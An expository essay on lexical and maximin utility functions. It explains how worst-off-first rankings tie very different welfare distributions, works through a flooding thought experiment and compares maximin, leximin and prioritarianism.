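# Lexical and worst-off-first utility functions: when very different outcomes count as equally good

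## Utility functions, ties and kinds of priority

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe what a person prefers or which outcomes are morally better. Most utility functions allow trade-offs, so that enough of one good makes up for the loss of another. Lexical and worst-off-first functions give one consideration, such as the welfare of the worst-off person or the avoidance of extreme suffering, priority over any amount of anything else. The word "lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same.

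Many functions of this kind give the same number to very different outcomes. If a function records only how the worst-off person fares, it ranks two societies equally when that person fares equally badly in both, even if everybody else flourishes in one and struggles in the other. An agent who chose by that number alone could turn the flourishing society into the struggling one and count no loss. Whether the fault lies in the idea of priority or in how the function expresses it depends on exact definitions.

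### Preference, utility and lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from a single relation, weak preference. An agent weakly prefers tea to coffee if she considers tea at least as desirable as coffee. If she also considers coffee at least as desirable as tea, she is indifferent between them. Otherwise, she strictly prefers tea.

Two conditions turn such comparisons into a ranking. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity requires that if she likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, she likes tea at least as much as water. Philosophers dispute both. It is not obvious that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and one who cannot has a gap in her ranking. A gap differs from a tie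 because indifference is a positive judgement that two options are equally desirable. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument, in which an agent with circular preferences makes a series of swaps, pays for one of them, and ends up with what she started with and less money.

A utility function represents a ranking with numbers. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein's *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023), an individual prefers *a* to *b*, regards *b* and *c* as equally desirable, and prefers *c* to *d*. The numbers 5, −1, −1 and −17 represent these preferences, and so would 3, 2, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. Every ranking of finitely many alternatives has a utility function. One way to build one is to assign 1 to the lowest-ranked alternatives, 2 to the lowest-ranked of those that remain, and so on.

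Numbers that show only the order of outcomes are called ordinal, and their averages are meaningless. For example, a gamble with an even chance of utility 2 or 4 has an average of 3, and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 5 has an average of 2.5. Relabeling the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5 and so reverses the ranking of the gambles.

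Choice under risk therefore needs numbers whose differences are meaningful, and Frank Ramsey, followed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, obtained them from lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. We could choose any other two numbers for Amsterdam and Cardiff, as long as Cardiff's is higher. With 1 and 5, for example, Bangkok gets 4, but its utility is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

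Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms ranks those lotteries by expected utility. Demski sets the four out in a short reference page:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: her comparisons never run in a circle.
- Independence: if she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, she also prefers a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Mixing the same third prize into both options, at the same odds, changes nothing.
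- Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse.

Demski words continuity slightly differently, saying that there is a probability at which the agent is indifferent between B and the mixture. Given the other three axioms, the two versions are equivalent. Continuity is the axiom that matters most for lexical views. Let A be an ordinary day with a small treat, B an ordinary day without it, and C a day of torture. Continuity implies that a gamble between A and C is preferable to B if the chance of C is small enough, perhaps one in a trillion. A person who refuses the gamble at every chance above zero violates the axiom, and no utility function with finite real values can represent her preferences over lotteries by expected utility.

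### Harmless and harmful ties

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome and so groups together outcomes with the same number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the agent is indifferent among the outcomes in each group. Economists call these groups indifference sets. This report uses the term *equal-value class* because the ranking may concern moral value rather than anyone's tastes.

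We can see what such a class can contain by writing each outcome as a list of welfare levels, one for each person. This assumes that welfare can be compared between people, which the holiday example does not establish. Two travellers may both put Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, even if one would love Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. Utilities built from lotteries therefore do not by themselves allow comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) assumes a measure of lifetime well-being on which both levels and differences are comparable across people, as does most of the literature on distribution.

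The welfare distributions (1, 10, 10) and (10, 1, 10) contain the same numbers attached to different people. Nearly every theory of distribution treats them as equally good, under a principle called Anonymity, which makes the value of a distribution independent of who has which level of welfare. In a move from the first to the second, the second person drops from 10 to 1 and has strong grounds for complaint. But the tie is harmless in the sense that the comparison counts her loss, and the first person's gain from 1 to 10 matches it.

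Maximin ranks distributions by their lowest welfare level, so (1, 10, 10) and (1, 2, 2) both score 1, even though two people are eight units worse off in the second and nobody is better off. This is a *Pareto-violating tie*, in which two outcomes count as equal although one is worse for somebody and better for nobody. It violates Strong Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

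Harmful ties are a slightly wider group than Pareto-violating ones. Maximin also ties (1, 10, 10) with (1, 11, 2), where one person gains one unit and another loses eight. Strong Pareto doesn't rank that pair, because someone gains, but the loss of eight still has no effect on the maximin score. Utilitarian ties are different because they take every loss into account. Utilitarians rank outcomes by total welfare, so they hold (10, 2, 25, 5) and (7, 5, 25, 5) equal, since both add up to 42. Many people think the second list is better, because three units have moved from a better-off person to a worse-off one. They disagree with utilitarians only about how much each unit should count.

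Harmful ties arise in two ways. The function may omit a feature, as maximin leaves out everyone except the worst off, or it may include the feature alongside an infinite term that absorbs finite differences. If an outcome contains something of infinite value, for example, adding 10 units of ordinary welfare gives the same infinite total as adding 2. An omission can be fixed by adding the missing feature to the function, but absorption requires a different arithmetic because the function already includes the feature.

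### Who has held lexical views

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, takes the term "lexical priority" from John Rawls. A theory involves lexical priority if it includes a reason for action that always takes precedence over promoting some good, however much of that good is at stake. Huemer states the thesis for an agent who knows for certain that the weightier reason applies, so the thesis leaves open what she should do when that reason only might apply. Each level in a lexical ranking of considerations is a *tier*, and a lower tier matters only when the options tie on every higher one.

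Knutsson (2016), in an introduction to such views under the name "value lexicality", traces them at least to Francis Hutcheson in the eighteenth century and, on one reading, to Aristotle.

| Who | What takes priority | Over what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immanuel Kant | keeping a promise | any good consequences of breaking it | Huemer |
| Elizabeth Anscombe | not knowingly punishing an innocent person | any good consequences | Huemer |
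| Robert Nozick | not violating rights against coercion | any good consequences | Huemer |
| John Henry Newman | avoiding one venial sin | any amount of worldly suffering | Huemer |
| John Stuart Mill, on the standard reading | intellectual pleasures | any quantity of merely sensory pleasure | Huemer |
| Some defenders of the sanctity of life | preventing death | preventing any amount of suffering | Huemer |
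| W. D. Ross | virtue | any amount of pleasure | Knutsson |
| Derek Parfit's perfectionism | the best things in life | any quantity of lesser goods | Huemer |
| Stuart Rachels | a moment of ecstasy | any duration of mild pleasure | Huemer |
| Larry Temkin, Erik Carlson, Dale Dorsey and others | avoiding such evils as torture or premature death | avoiding any amount of mild discomfort | Knutsson |
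| Jamie Mayerfeld | preventing one person's lifelong torture | lifelong bliss for any number of others | Knutsson |

Some of these attributions are less certain than others. Huemer points out that Nozick nearly withdraws his absolutism in a footnote, and at least two scholars reject the standard reading of Mill. The attribution to Parfit is clearer. He thought that no quantity of lesser music could make up for the loss of Mozart's, and he hoped that this kind of priority would block what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

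The claims also differ in strength. Under strong lexicality, as Knutsson defines it, any amount of the graver evil is worse than any amount of the lesser one. Newman's claim about a single venial sin fits this definition. Weak lexicality requires only that *some* amount of the graver evil be worse than any amount of the lesser one, and that amount could be as large as all the horrors of every war zone in the world.

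### Finite weights and absolute priority

Concern for the worse off need not be lexical. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) described the Priority View, now usually called prioritarianism, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Although he had treated Mozart's music as lexically superior, he said that priority for the worse off is not absolute, and that large enough benefits to the better off could outweigh benefits to the worse off.

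He took his example from Thomas Nagel. A family has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. In the city, the healthy child would have a welfare level of 20 and the disabled child, who could get treatment there, a level of 10. In the suburb, their levels would be 25 and 9. Utilitarians add up the levels and choose the suburb, where the total is 34 rather than 30. Prioritarians first apply a function *g* to each level and then add up the results. This function is strictly increasing, so more welfare always yields a higher value, and strictly concave, so each further unit of welfare adds less than the one before.

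How much priority this gives depends on *g*. If *g* is the square root, the suburb still scores higher, at 8 to about 7.63. If *g*(*w*) is −1/*w*, which bends more sharply, the city scores slightly higher, at −0.150 to about −0.151. If the healthy child's level in the suburb then rises from 25 to 30, the suburb scores higher again, at about −0.144. Absolute priority is the limiting view on which any gain to the worse off outweighs any gains to the better off. On this view, the city is better in every version, even if the suburb would put the healthy child at a million. Below, "strictly prioritarian" refers to this limiting view.

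Prioritarianism with finite weights satisfies Strong Pareto. Because *g* is strictly increasing, the sum rises whenever somebody's welfare rises and nobody's falls. With *g*(*w*) = −1/*w*, for example, the list (1, 10, 10) scores −1.2, higher than the −2 for (1, 2, 2). However strong the priority for the worse off, it produces no Pareto-violating ties as long as every person's welfare keeps some positive weight.

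Absolute priority applies only when the interests of the worse off and the better off conflict, so it doesn't determine whether (1, 10, 10) and (1, 2, 2) are equally good. Moving from the first to the second involves no such conflict, because the worst-off person stays at 1. Maximin treats the two lists as equally good, but leximin ranks (1, 10, 10) higher because it breaks maximin's ties by comparing the second-lowest level and then, if needed, the third.

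### Why a full lexical order has few ties

It is puzzling that people criticise lexical views for treating very different outcomes as equal, because a lexical ranking, taken whole, has almost no ties. The standard example in economics ranks bundles of two goods by the amount of the first good and uses the second only to break ties. Two different bundles differ in at least one of the goods, so one always ranks higher. In *Ex 1.13*, an answer to a textbook exercise, Caley (2003) quotes the economist Charles Blackorby as saying that "each indifference set is a single point". An anonymous ranking can still tie outcomes that differ only in who holds which position, such as (1, 10, 10) and (10, 1, 10), but those ties are harmless.

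The harmful ties appear when somebody keeps only the first tier. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, distinguish a lexicographic preference from what they call a dominant one, in which the individual cares about only one attribute. With three attributes, the utility function *u*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *x*₁ represents a dominant preference. This preference violates strong monotonicity, which requires that more of any attribute, with no less of the others, is always better. Strong monotonicity is the counterpart of Strong Pareto, with attributes in place of persons. The two preferences are easy to confuse in experiments on consumer choice because they lead to the same choice unless the options tie on the most important attribute.

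One reason to drop the lower tiers is to get a single number, but sometimes a single number can represent all the tiers. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema with 40 rows and 50 columns and a viewer who wants above all to sit far back and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. With rows numbered from the screen and columns from the left, the utility 50 × (row − 1) + (51 − column) runs from 1 for the worst seat to 2,000 for the best and reproduces her order without ties. This works because moving back one row adds 50 points, while moving across a whole row changes the total by only 49. A single number can also work when the supply of the lesser good is unlimited, provided both goods come in whole units. If *x* is the amount of the more important good and *y* the amount of the lesser one, *x* + *y*/(1 + *y*) ranks every pair lexically, since the second term grows with *y* but never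 reaches 1.

These numbers are ordinal, however, and taking their expectations does not preserve the priority of row over column. A guaranteed seat at the right-hand end of row 40 has utility 1,951. A gamble with a 99% chance of the best seat in that row and a 1% chance of the best seat in row 39 has expected utility 1,999.5. An expected-utility maximiser takes the gamble, but a viewer who would not risk her row for a better column keeps the guaranteed seat. Theorists who want the priority to hold under risk keep the tiers separate and give each outcome a vector of utilities, as *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* does.

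If both goods can vary continuously, no real-valued function can represent the lexical ranking, even ordinally. Gérard Debreu published this result in 1954, and the proof is short. Let an outcome be a point (*x*, *y*) on the plane, with *x* taking lexical priority over *y*, and suppose that some real-valued function *u* represents the ranking.

1. For every real number *x*, the outcome (*x*, 1) is better than (*x*, 0), so *u*(*x*, 1) is greater than *u*(*x*, 0). Between these two values lies an interval of positive length.
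2. Take any *z* greater than *x*. The outcome (*z*, 0) is better than (*x*, 1), because *x* has priority, so *u*(*z*, 0) is greater than *u*(*x*, 1). The interval for *z* therefore lies wholly above the interval for *x*, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval of positive length contains a rational number, that is, a fraction. Pick one from each interval. Since the intervals do not overlap, different values of *x* get different fractions.
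4. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers. But the fractions are countable (one can arrange them in an endless list) and the real numbers are not. So *u* cannot exist.

The argument gives a stronger conclusion if we allow *u* to tie outcomes that the lexical order ranks, provided it never puts a worse outcome above a better one. The intervals still cannot overlap, so only countably many of them can have positive length. The same holds if we replace 0 and 1 by any other pair of values for *y*. So at all but countably many levels of *x*, *u* is completely flat in *y*, and the score depends only on the amount of the first good.

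## Does equal value make harming others permissible?

Suppose that three farmers live along a river. Ana, the poorest, has a welfare level of 1, and her neighbours Ben and Carla have 10 each. Ana could open a sluice gate that would flood their fields and bring them both down to 2. She would gain nothing by it, and nothing else she could do would raise her own level. Maximin gives (1, 10, 10) and (1, 2, 2) the same score, and a short argument leads from that tie to a permission to open the gate:

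1. The outcome with the flood is exactly as good as the outcome without it.
2. Whether an agent may do something depends only on the value of its outcome or, if the outcome is uncertain, on the value of the lottery she would be choosing.
3. When several options tie for best, she may choose any of them.
4. Therefore Ana may open the gate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks Ana must leave the gate shut has to reject at least one premise. Philosophers usually use this kind of argument to discredit a value function. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers a function on which breaking a duty has infinite negative value. Every act that risks breaking the duty then has the same expected value, so all such acts are equally permissible, even those certain to break it. Barrington finds this unacceptable and looks for a different function, in effect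 rejecting the first premise and keeping the second and third.

### Are the outcomes equally good?

Strong Pareto implies that the outcomes with and without the flood are not equally good, since the flood is worse for Ben and Carla and better for nobody. Dominance, the matching principle for options with several attributes, implies the same if we treat each person's welfare as an attribute.

Someone who values equality might see something good in (1, 2, 2), where the gap between top and bottom is 1 instead of 9. But for the outcomes to tie, the gain in equality would have to offset the neighbours' losses exactly, and the same would have to be true for (1, 3, 3), (1, 9, 9) and every other pair of levels above Ana's. This happens if we measure inequality as the average distance above the worst-off person and subtract it from average welfare. (1, 10, 10) then scores 7 − 6 = 1, and (1, 2, 2)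 scores 5/3 − 2/3 = 1. The score is always the lowest level, because the subtraction removes everything above it. On this measure, each unit that a better-off person gains does exactly as much harm by increasing inequality as it does good by increasing welfare. It is hard to see why anyone would choose that exchange rate except to arrive at maximin.

A theorist who ranks outcomes by leximin but reports only the lowest level can also reject the first premise without changing her view of what matters. She gives the same score to some outcomes that she ranks differently, so for her equal scores do not mean equal value. She considers the outcome in which Ana's neighbours are better off to be the better one. The premise is a problem only for someone who believes that only the worst-off person's level matters.

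### Does value alone decide what Ana may do?

The second premise is a form of consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that consequentialists assess choices by the states of affairs they bring about, whereas deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. Robert Nozick's side constraints are a well-known example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he holds that I must not kill one person even if that is the only way to stop somebody else from killing three. A constraint that holds when breaking it would lead to a better outcome surely also holds when the outcomes are equally good. So if Ben and Carla have a right that Ana not flood their land, she must leave the gate shut, however their losses affect the maximin score.

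Some reasons to doubt the second premise have nothing to do with lexical priority. Suppose Ana could turn (1, 10, 10) into (10, 1, 10) by seizing Ben's farm. These outcomes are equally good by Anonymity, but few people would infer that she may take the farm. Nozick gives utilitarians a harsher case in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Somebody kills a person painlessly and at once creates another, who will be as happy as the victim would have been. Total happiness and its distribution stay the same. Nozick concludes that utilitarians need a further theory for such cases, and he suspects that this theory would become the main one.

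Vinding (2022) observes in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* that someone could give the reduction of extreme suffering lexical priority over everything else of value and still accept non-consequentialist duties that sometimes require other actions. But the outcomes remain equally good even if there is a duty not to harm, and this matters when nobody is violating a right. Suppose a storm has opened the gate and Ana could shut it by turning a wheel beside her. Nozick's rights don't require her to do so, because a right against being harmed is not a right to protection from harm. Many deontologists draw a similar line between holding a baby's head under water and failing to lift a baby out of a puddle. They may well think that we have a duty to lift the baby out, but if that duty comes from the value of the outcome, Ana has no corresponding duty to turn the wheel, because by maximin the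 outcome is no better if she saves her neighbours' fields.

Nozick's discussion of compensation also doesn't rely on the value function. In one chapter he allows people to cross others' moral boundaries if they compensate them fully. Ana could then flood the fields only if she brought Ben and Carla back up to 10. This rule depends on how much each person loses, but those losses are measured by Ben's and Carla's own welfare levels, not by how good the outcome is overall.

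Another approach builds the constraint into the agent's aims. *Consequentializing Constraints* contrasts an outright restriction on certain acts with a "teleological" approach, which gives each agent the aim of minimising her own performances of those acts. That aim has priority over minimising such acts by everybody. The two outcomes then no longer tie from Ana's point of view, because in one of them she has flooded somebody's land. This only partly repairs the function. If all that counts is the number of floods she causes, opening the gate a little and bringing her neighbours down to 9 is as bad as opening it fully and bringing them down to 2. To rank these acts differently, the function has to include how much Ben and Carla lose, which means including the welfare of people who are not worst off.

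Philosophers also disagree about whether a constraint affects anything beyond the agent's own choice. *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, an essay introducing the paper *Preference and Prevention*, distinguishes "quiet" from "robust" deontology. On the quiet view, constraints limit what we may do but don't change which outcomes we should prefer. On the robust view, they also change which outcomes we should prefer. Suppose a traveller accepts maximin and quiet deontology, and sees Ana walking towards the gate. He believes she would be acting wrongly, but he has no reason to hope she turns back.

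### Tie-breaking rules

The third premise is standard in theories of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two rules. Optimisation permits an option if it is at least as good as every alternative. What Amartya Sen calls maximisation permits an option if no alternative is better. When two options are equally good and no other option is better, both rules permit either one. Satisficing is more lenient, since it requires only that an option be good enough. Critics object that it permits people to prevent good things from happening for no reason.

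To rule out flooding the fields, we need a stricter way to choose among options that tie for best. If Ana tossed a coin, she would flood the fields half the time. If she always left things as they are, she would protect Ben and Carla as long as their fields are dry. But if the storm had already flooded the fields, she would leave them under water even though she could drain them without making anyone worse off.

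A better rule is to choose, among the tied options, the one in which the other people do best. But an agent who follows this rule compares outcomes first by the lowest level and then, if those levels are equal, by everyone else's welfare, which is a lexical ranking with two tiers. Barrington describes the lexicographic model of absolute duties in the same way, with agents maximising the value of keeping their duties and turning to ordinary consequences only to break ties. Calling the tie-breaker a mere procedure, and no part of what makes outcomes good, would change none of Ana's choices. It would also be an odd view for her to hold, because she leaves the gate shut to make Ben and Carla better off, and that is as good a reason as any to call the outcome better.

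Breaking ties by total welfare removes every Pareto-violating tie from any score that, like maximin, never rises when somebody becomes worse off and nobody becomes better off. If outcome *y* is worse than outcome *x* for somebody and better for nobody, the first score of *x* is at least as high as that of *y*. If it is higher, *x* ranks higher on that score, and if it is the same, *x* ranks higher on total welfare. Any other tie-breaker that rises with each person's welfare works equally well. A tie-breaker that leaves somebody out is not enough. For example, breaking maximin's ties by the second-lowest level alone still leaves (1, 2, 10) level with (1, 2, 2).

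### Are the outcomes on a par rather than equal?

A defender of the function might say that the tie was never meant to show that the two outcomes are equally good. They may instead be incomparable, or comparable in some looser way. In Joseph Raz's classic example, somebody can become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, yet it doesn't seem to be. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposed "on a par" as a fourth relation alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good".

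In *Hard Choices*, Chang illustrates what she calls the small-improvement argument with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. You taste both and find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier than it was, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. So the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty. If they had been, anything tastier than the plain pie would also have been tastier than the sorbet, including the pie with cream. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since you are the authority on what tastes better to you. Others think such cases are vague, so it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

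The same test distinguishes a harmful tie from both equality and parity. Suppose there are two options, *x* and *y*, neither of which seems better than the other, and we improve *x* slightly in a way that benefits somebody and harms nobody. In the case of a harmful tie, suppose the improvement goes to people other than the worst off.

| How *x* and *y* are related | Does improved *x* beat *x*? | Does improved *x* beat *y*? |
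|---|---|---|
| Equal in the ordinary way | Yes | Yes |
| On a par | Yes | No |
| In the same harmful equal-value class | No | No |

We can improve *x* = (1, 2, 2) to (1, 3, 3). By maximin, the result is still no better than *y* = (1, 10, 10), which looks like parity. But it is also no better than (1, 2, 2), even though Ben and Carla are both better off, because maximin does not count their extra units as an improvement. In the dessert case, by contrast, you prefer the pie with cream to the pie without it.

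If the improvement goes to Ana instead, the result looks like ordinary equality. Raising her level by a hundredth gives (1.01, 2, 2), which is better under maximin than both (1, 2, 2) and (1, 10, 10). Any increase in the lowest level, the only thing maximin measures, is enough to break the tie, whereas a small gain in something relevant would not be enough if the options were on a par.

Pareto-violating ties also lack the conflict that makes choices hard. Chang describes a hard choice as one in which each alternative is better than the other in some relevant respects. The flood isn't better for anyone in any relevant respect. Parity is more plausible for (1, 10, 10) and (1, 11, 2), where Ben gains one unit and Carla loses eight, though most people would find even that choice easy.

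Parity would not rule out the flood either. Chang thinks we may choose either of two options that are on a par, and Sen's rule also permits either, because neither is worse. If the outcomes were incomparable and we applied optimisation, Ana would have no justification for opening the gate or for leaving it shut.

### A chain of indifferent swaps

The tie between (1, 10, 10) and (1, 2, 2) is one of many, and an agent can move through them step by step:

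(1, 10, 10) → (1, 5, 10) → (1, 5, 5) → (1, 1, 5) → (1, 1, 1)

The lowest level is 1 throughout, so an agent who follows maximin is indifferent to each swap and may accept it. At the end, Ben and Carla have lost nine units each and nobody has gained anything, yet the agent has never chosen an outcome she ranks below the one she had. The chain stops at (1, 1, 1) because any further loss would lower the minimum.

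Her preferences are complete and transitive, so this is not the usual money pump. Transitivity also means she could have gone from the first outcome to the last in a single move. The stages show how a policy of small, seemingly neutral changes could bring everybody down to the level of the worst off. She is free to refuse every swap, but maximin gives her no reason to. A utilitarian can make indifferent swaps too, but each one keeps total welfare the same, so they never lead to an outcome that is worse for somebody and better for nobody. Indifferent swaps also never lead to such an outcome under any other function that rises with each person's welfare.

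People who accept parity face a chain that looks similar. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values, a woman picks a musical career over a legal one, later switches to a slightly worse legal career, and then switches to a musical career slightly worse than the one she started with. If the two careers are on a par each time, she may make every switch, and yet she ends up worse off. Three replies try to stop her:

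- Hsieh argues that a career needs commitment, so constant switching undermines what made either one worth choosing.
- John Broome argues that in choosing law over music she also turned down any lesser musical career. If she takes one later, she has to disown her earlier choice.
- Chang argues that by committing herself to one of two options on a par, a person can create a new reason to stay with it.

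None of these replies helps Ben and Carla much. The musician thinks her last career is worse than her first, so she might reasonably give something up to go back. Someone who accepts only maximin counts (1, 1, 1) and (1, 10, 10) as equally good, and would give up nothing of value on her scale to return to (1, 10, 10). She could commit herself to keeping (1, 10, 10), but maximin gives her no more reason to do so than to commit herself to (1, 1, 1).

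### Side effects on the higher tier

In practice, harming one person rarely leaves everyone else unaffected. Ben and Carla may employ Ana in bad years, or the flood may do more damage than she expects and leave one of them poorer than she is. If there is a 1% chance that Ben ends up at 0, the expected lowest level falls from 1 to 0.99, and an agent who maximises it will leave the gate shut. A defender of lexical priority can therefore say that exact ties occur only in thought experiments.

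Vinding develops this reply to defend suffering-focused views against the objection that they would have us ignore mild suffering. He gives two practical reasons for relieving it. People who get used to ignoring mild suffering may come to ignore severe suffering as well. More importantly, we often can't tell mild suffering from severe, since a severely depressed person may look fine, and a patient who wakes in agony under anaesthesia may look unconscious. In his example, we can help either a billion small beings, each with a 10% chance of being capable of the gravest kind of suffering, or a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. If the two groups are otherwise alike, we should expect 100 million beings capable of such suffering in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so the small beings take priority even though each one probably can't suffer that badly. Apart from these practical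 reasons, Vinding says that lexical views usually count a reduction in mild suffering as an improvement when other things are equal, so mild suffering still matters at a lower tier.

The argument from habit is the weaker of the two because it depends on a doubtful piece of psychology. Nozick criticised a version of it, the claim that cruelty to animals is wrong only because it makes people more likely to be cruel to one another. He asked why, if harming animals were all right in itself, it would make someone who sees the difference between animals and people more dangerous to people, and whether butchers commit more murders. The claim would also give the last person on earth no reason to spare an animal. The argument from uncertainty about who is suffering doesn't depend on such psychology, and that uncertainty is present in almost every real decision.

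Even so, this account gives the wrong reason for leaving the gate shut. The obvious objection to the flood is that it harms Ben and Carla, but on this account their losses matter only if they might lower the minimum. If Ben had 1,000 to lose instead of 10, and the chance of his ending up at 0 were still 1%, there would be no stronger reason to prevent the flood. Nozick raises the same difficulty when he asks whether we forbid murder only to keep potential victims from worrying. A utilitarian who sees nothing else wrong with killing and replacing people would have trouble explaining what potential victims are worried about.

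Side effects can also count in favour of harming others. Suppose the flood could not lower the minimum and left a little silt on Ana's land, which raised her level from 1 to 1.001. Maximin would then require her to open the gate, even though Ben and Carla would still fall from 10 to 2.

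## Absolute priority for the worst off

Maximin is the simplest rule that gives the worst off absolute priority. It ranks outcomes only by their lowest level, so (1, 10, 10), (1, 2, 2), (1, 1, 1) and every other outcome with a lowest level of 1 are equally good under this rule.

Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, place maximin at the extremely egalitarian end of theories of distribution, yet it ignores most inequalities. Transferring two units from the best-off person in (1, 2, 8) to the second person produces (1, 4, 6). Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, this is an improvement, as is any transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person that narrows the gap between them without loss. Maximin ranks the two outcomes equally because the worst-off person has one unit in both.

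### The person nobody can help

These ties matter more because an agent often can't help the worst-off person. Suppose a hospital has a patient with an untreatable illness, whose welfare will be −50 whatever the staff do. Two other patients will be at 10 with treatment and at 1 without it. The outcomes (−50, 10, 10) and (−50, 1, 1) both score −50, so maximin gives the staff no reason to treat either of them. It would also give the staff no reason to stop the two from sinking to −49, because their welfare affects the score only if one of them falls below −50.

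The problem gets worse as the population grows, because the worst-off person is then more likely to be someone we cannot help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on prioritarianism ranks whole possible worlds by the lifetime well-being of the people in them. If we apply maximin to whole worlds, the worst-off person may have died centuries ago. Her lifetime well-being is fixed, so maximin counts all our choices as equally good, except those that might produce a life even worse than hers.

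### How continuity produces the ties

The principle behind maximin is Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond. If a worse-off person gains, a better-off person loses, the two keep their order and nobody else is affected, then the new outcome is at least as good as the old one, however small the gain and however large the loss. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) compares this principle with two related ones. Pigou–Dalton applies only if the gain equals the loss. Strong Equity applies in the same cases as Hammond equity but requires the new outcome to be better, and maximin violates it.

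Bosmans and Ooghe prove that maximin is the only transitive ranking that satisfies four conditions:

- Anonymity.
- Weak Pareto: an outcome is better if it is better for everybody.
- Continuity: if an outcome is at least as good as each of a series of others, it is at least as good as the outcome that the series approaches, and likewise for "at least as bad". This condition concerns small changes in welfare, whereas the Archimedean axiom concerns small changes in probability.
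- Weak Hammond equity: Hammond equity restricted to cases with one worst-off person and everybody else on a single higher level.

Their proof first shows that any rise in the lowest level is an improvement. Take (1.01, 2, 2) and (1, 10, 10):

1. By Weak Pareto, (1.002, 11, 11) is better than (1, 10, 10).
2. By weak Hammond equity, (1.004, 1.006, 1.006) is at least as good as (1.002, 11, 11). The worst-off person gains 0.002 and the other two lose almost ten units each.
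3. By Weak Pareto, (1.01, 2, 2) is better than (1.004, 1.006, 1.006).
4. By transitivity, (1.01, 2, 2) is better than (1, 10, 10).

Continuity then implies that (1, 2, 2) and (1, 10, 10) are equally good. Adding the same small amount to every level in (1, 2, 2) raises the lowest level above 1, so the result is better than (1, 10, 10) however small the amount. As the amount shrinks to zero, continuity implies that (1, 2, 2) itself is at least as good as (1, 10, 10). The same argument with subtraction shows that (1, 10, 10) is at least as good as (1, 2, 2).

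### Leximin

Hammond proved in 1976 that if we keep anonymity and Hammond equity but replace continuity with Strong Pareto, the only possible rule is leximin. Someone who accepts anonymity and Hammond equity therefore has to choose between continuity, which leads to the ties of maximin, and Strong Pareto, which rules them out.

Leximin starts with the lowest levels, as maximin does, and moves up one position whenever there is a tie. For example, sorted from lowest to highest, (4, 1, 9, 4) becomes (1, 4, 4, 9), and (9, 4, 1, 3) becomes (1, 3, 4, 9). The first numbers are equal, and the first outcome is better because its second number is 4 rather than 3. Leximin compares positions, and different people may hold the same position in the two outcomes. In the hospital, the two lists tie at −50 and differ at the second number, so the staff should treat the patients they can help.

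d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, credit the definition to Amartya Sen, who discussed the rule in 1970 in connection with the work of John Rawls. Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* the following year. His difference principle concerns the worst-off group's share of goods such as income and opportunity, and maximin and leximin are versions of it for individual welfare.

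d'Aspremont and Gevers also give an argument for leximin that does not begin from concern for the worst off. Imagine a planner who can tell which of two people is worse off but can't tell whose gain is larger. Suppose the planner accepts anonymity, Strong Pareto and two further conditions: the ranking of two outcomes depends only on welfare in those two, and people whose welfare is the same in every outcome don't affect the ranking. Only leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which gives the best-off person priority, then remain. If the planner has even a minimal objection to leximax, leximin is the only choice. A planner who can compare gains but not levels ends up with utilitarianism instead.

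The argument relies on the odd assumption that the planner can compare people's levels of well-being but not their gains. d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves think that if we allow comparisons between people, it is natural to assume that both are comparable. The argument then no longer singles out leximin, because the planner can also use rules that weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

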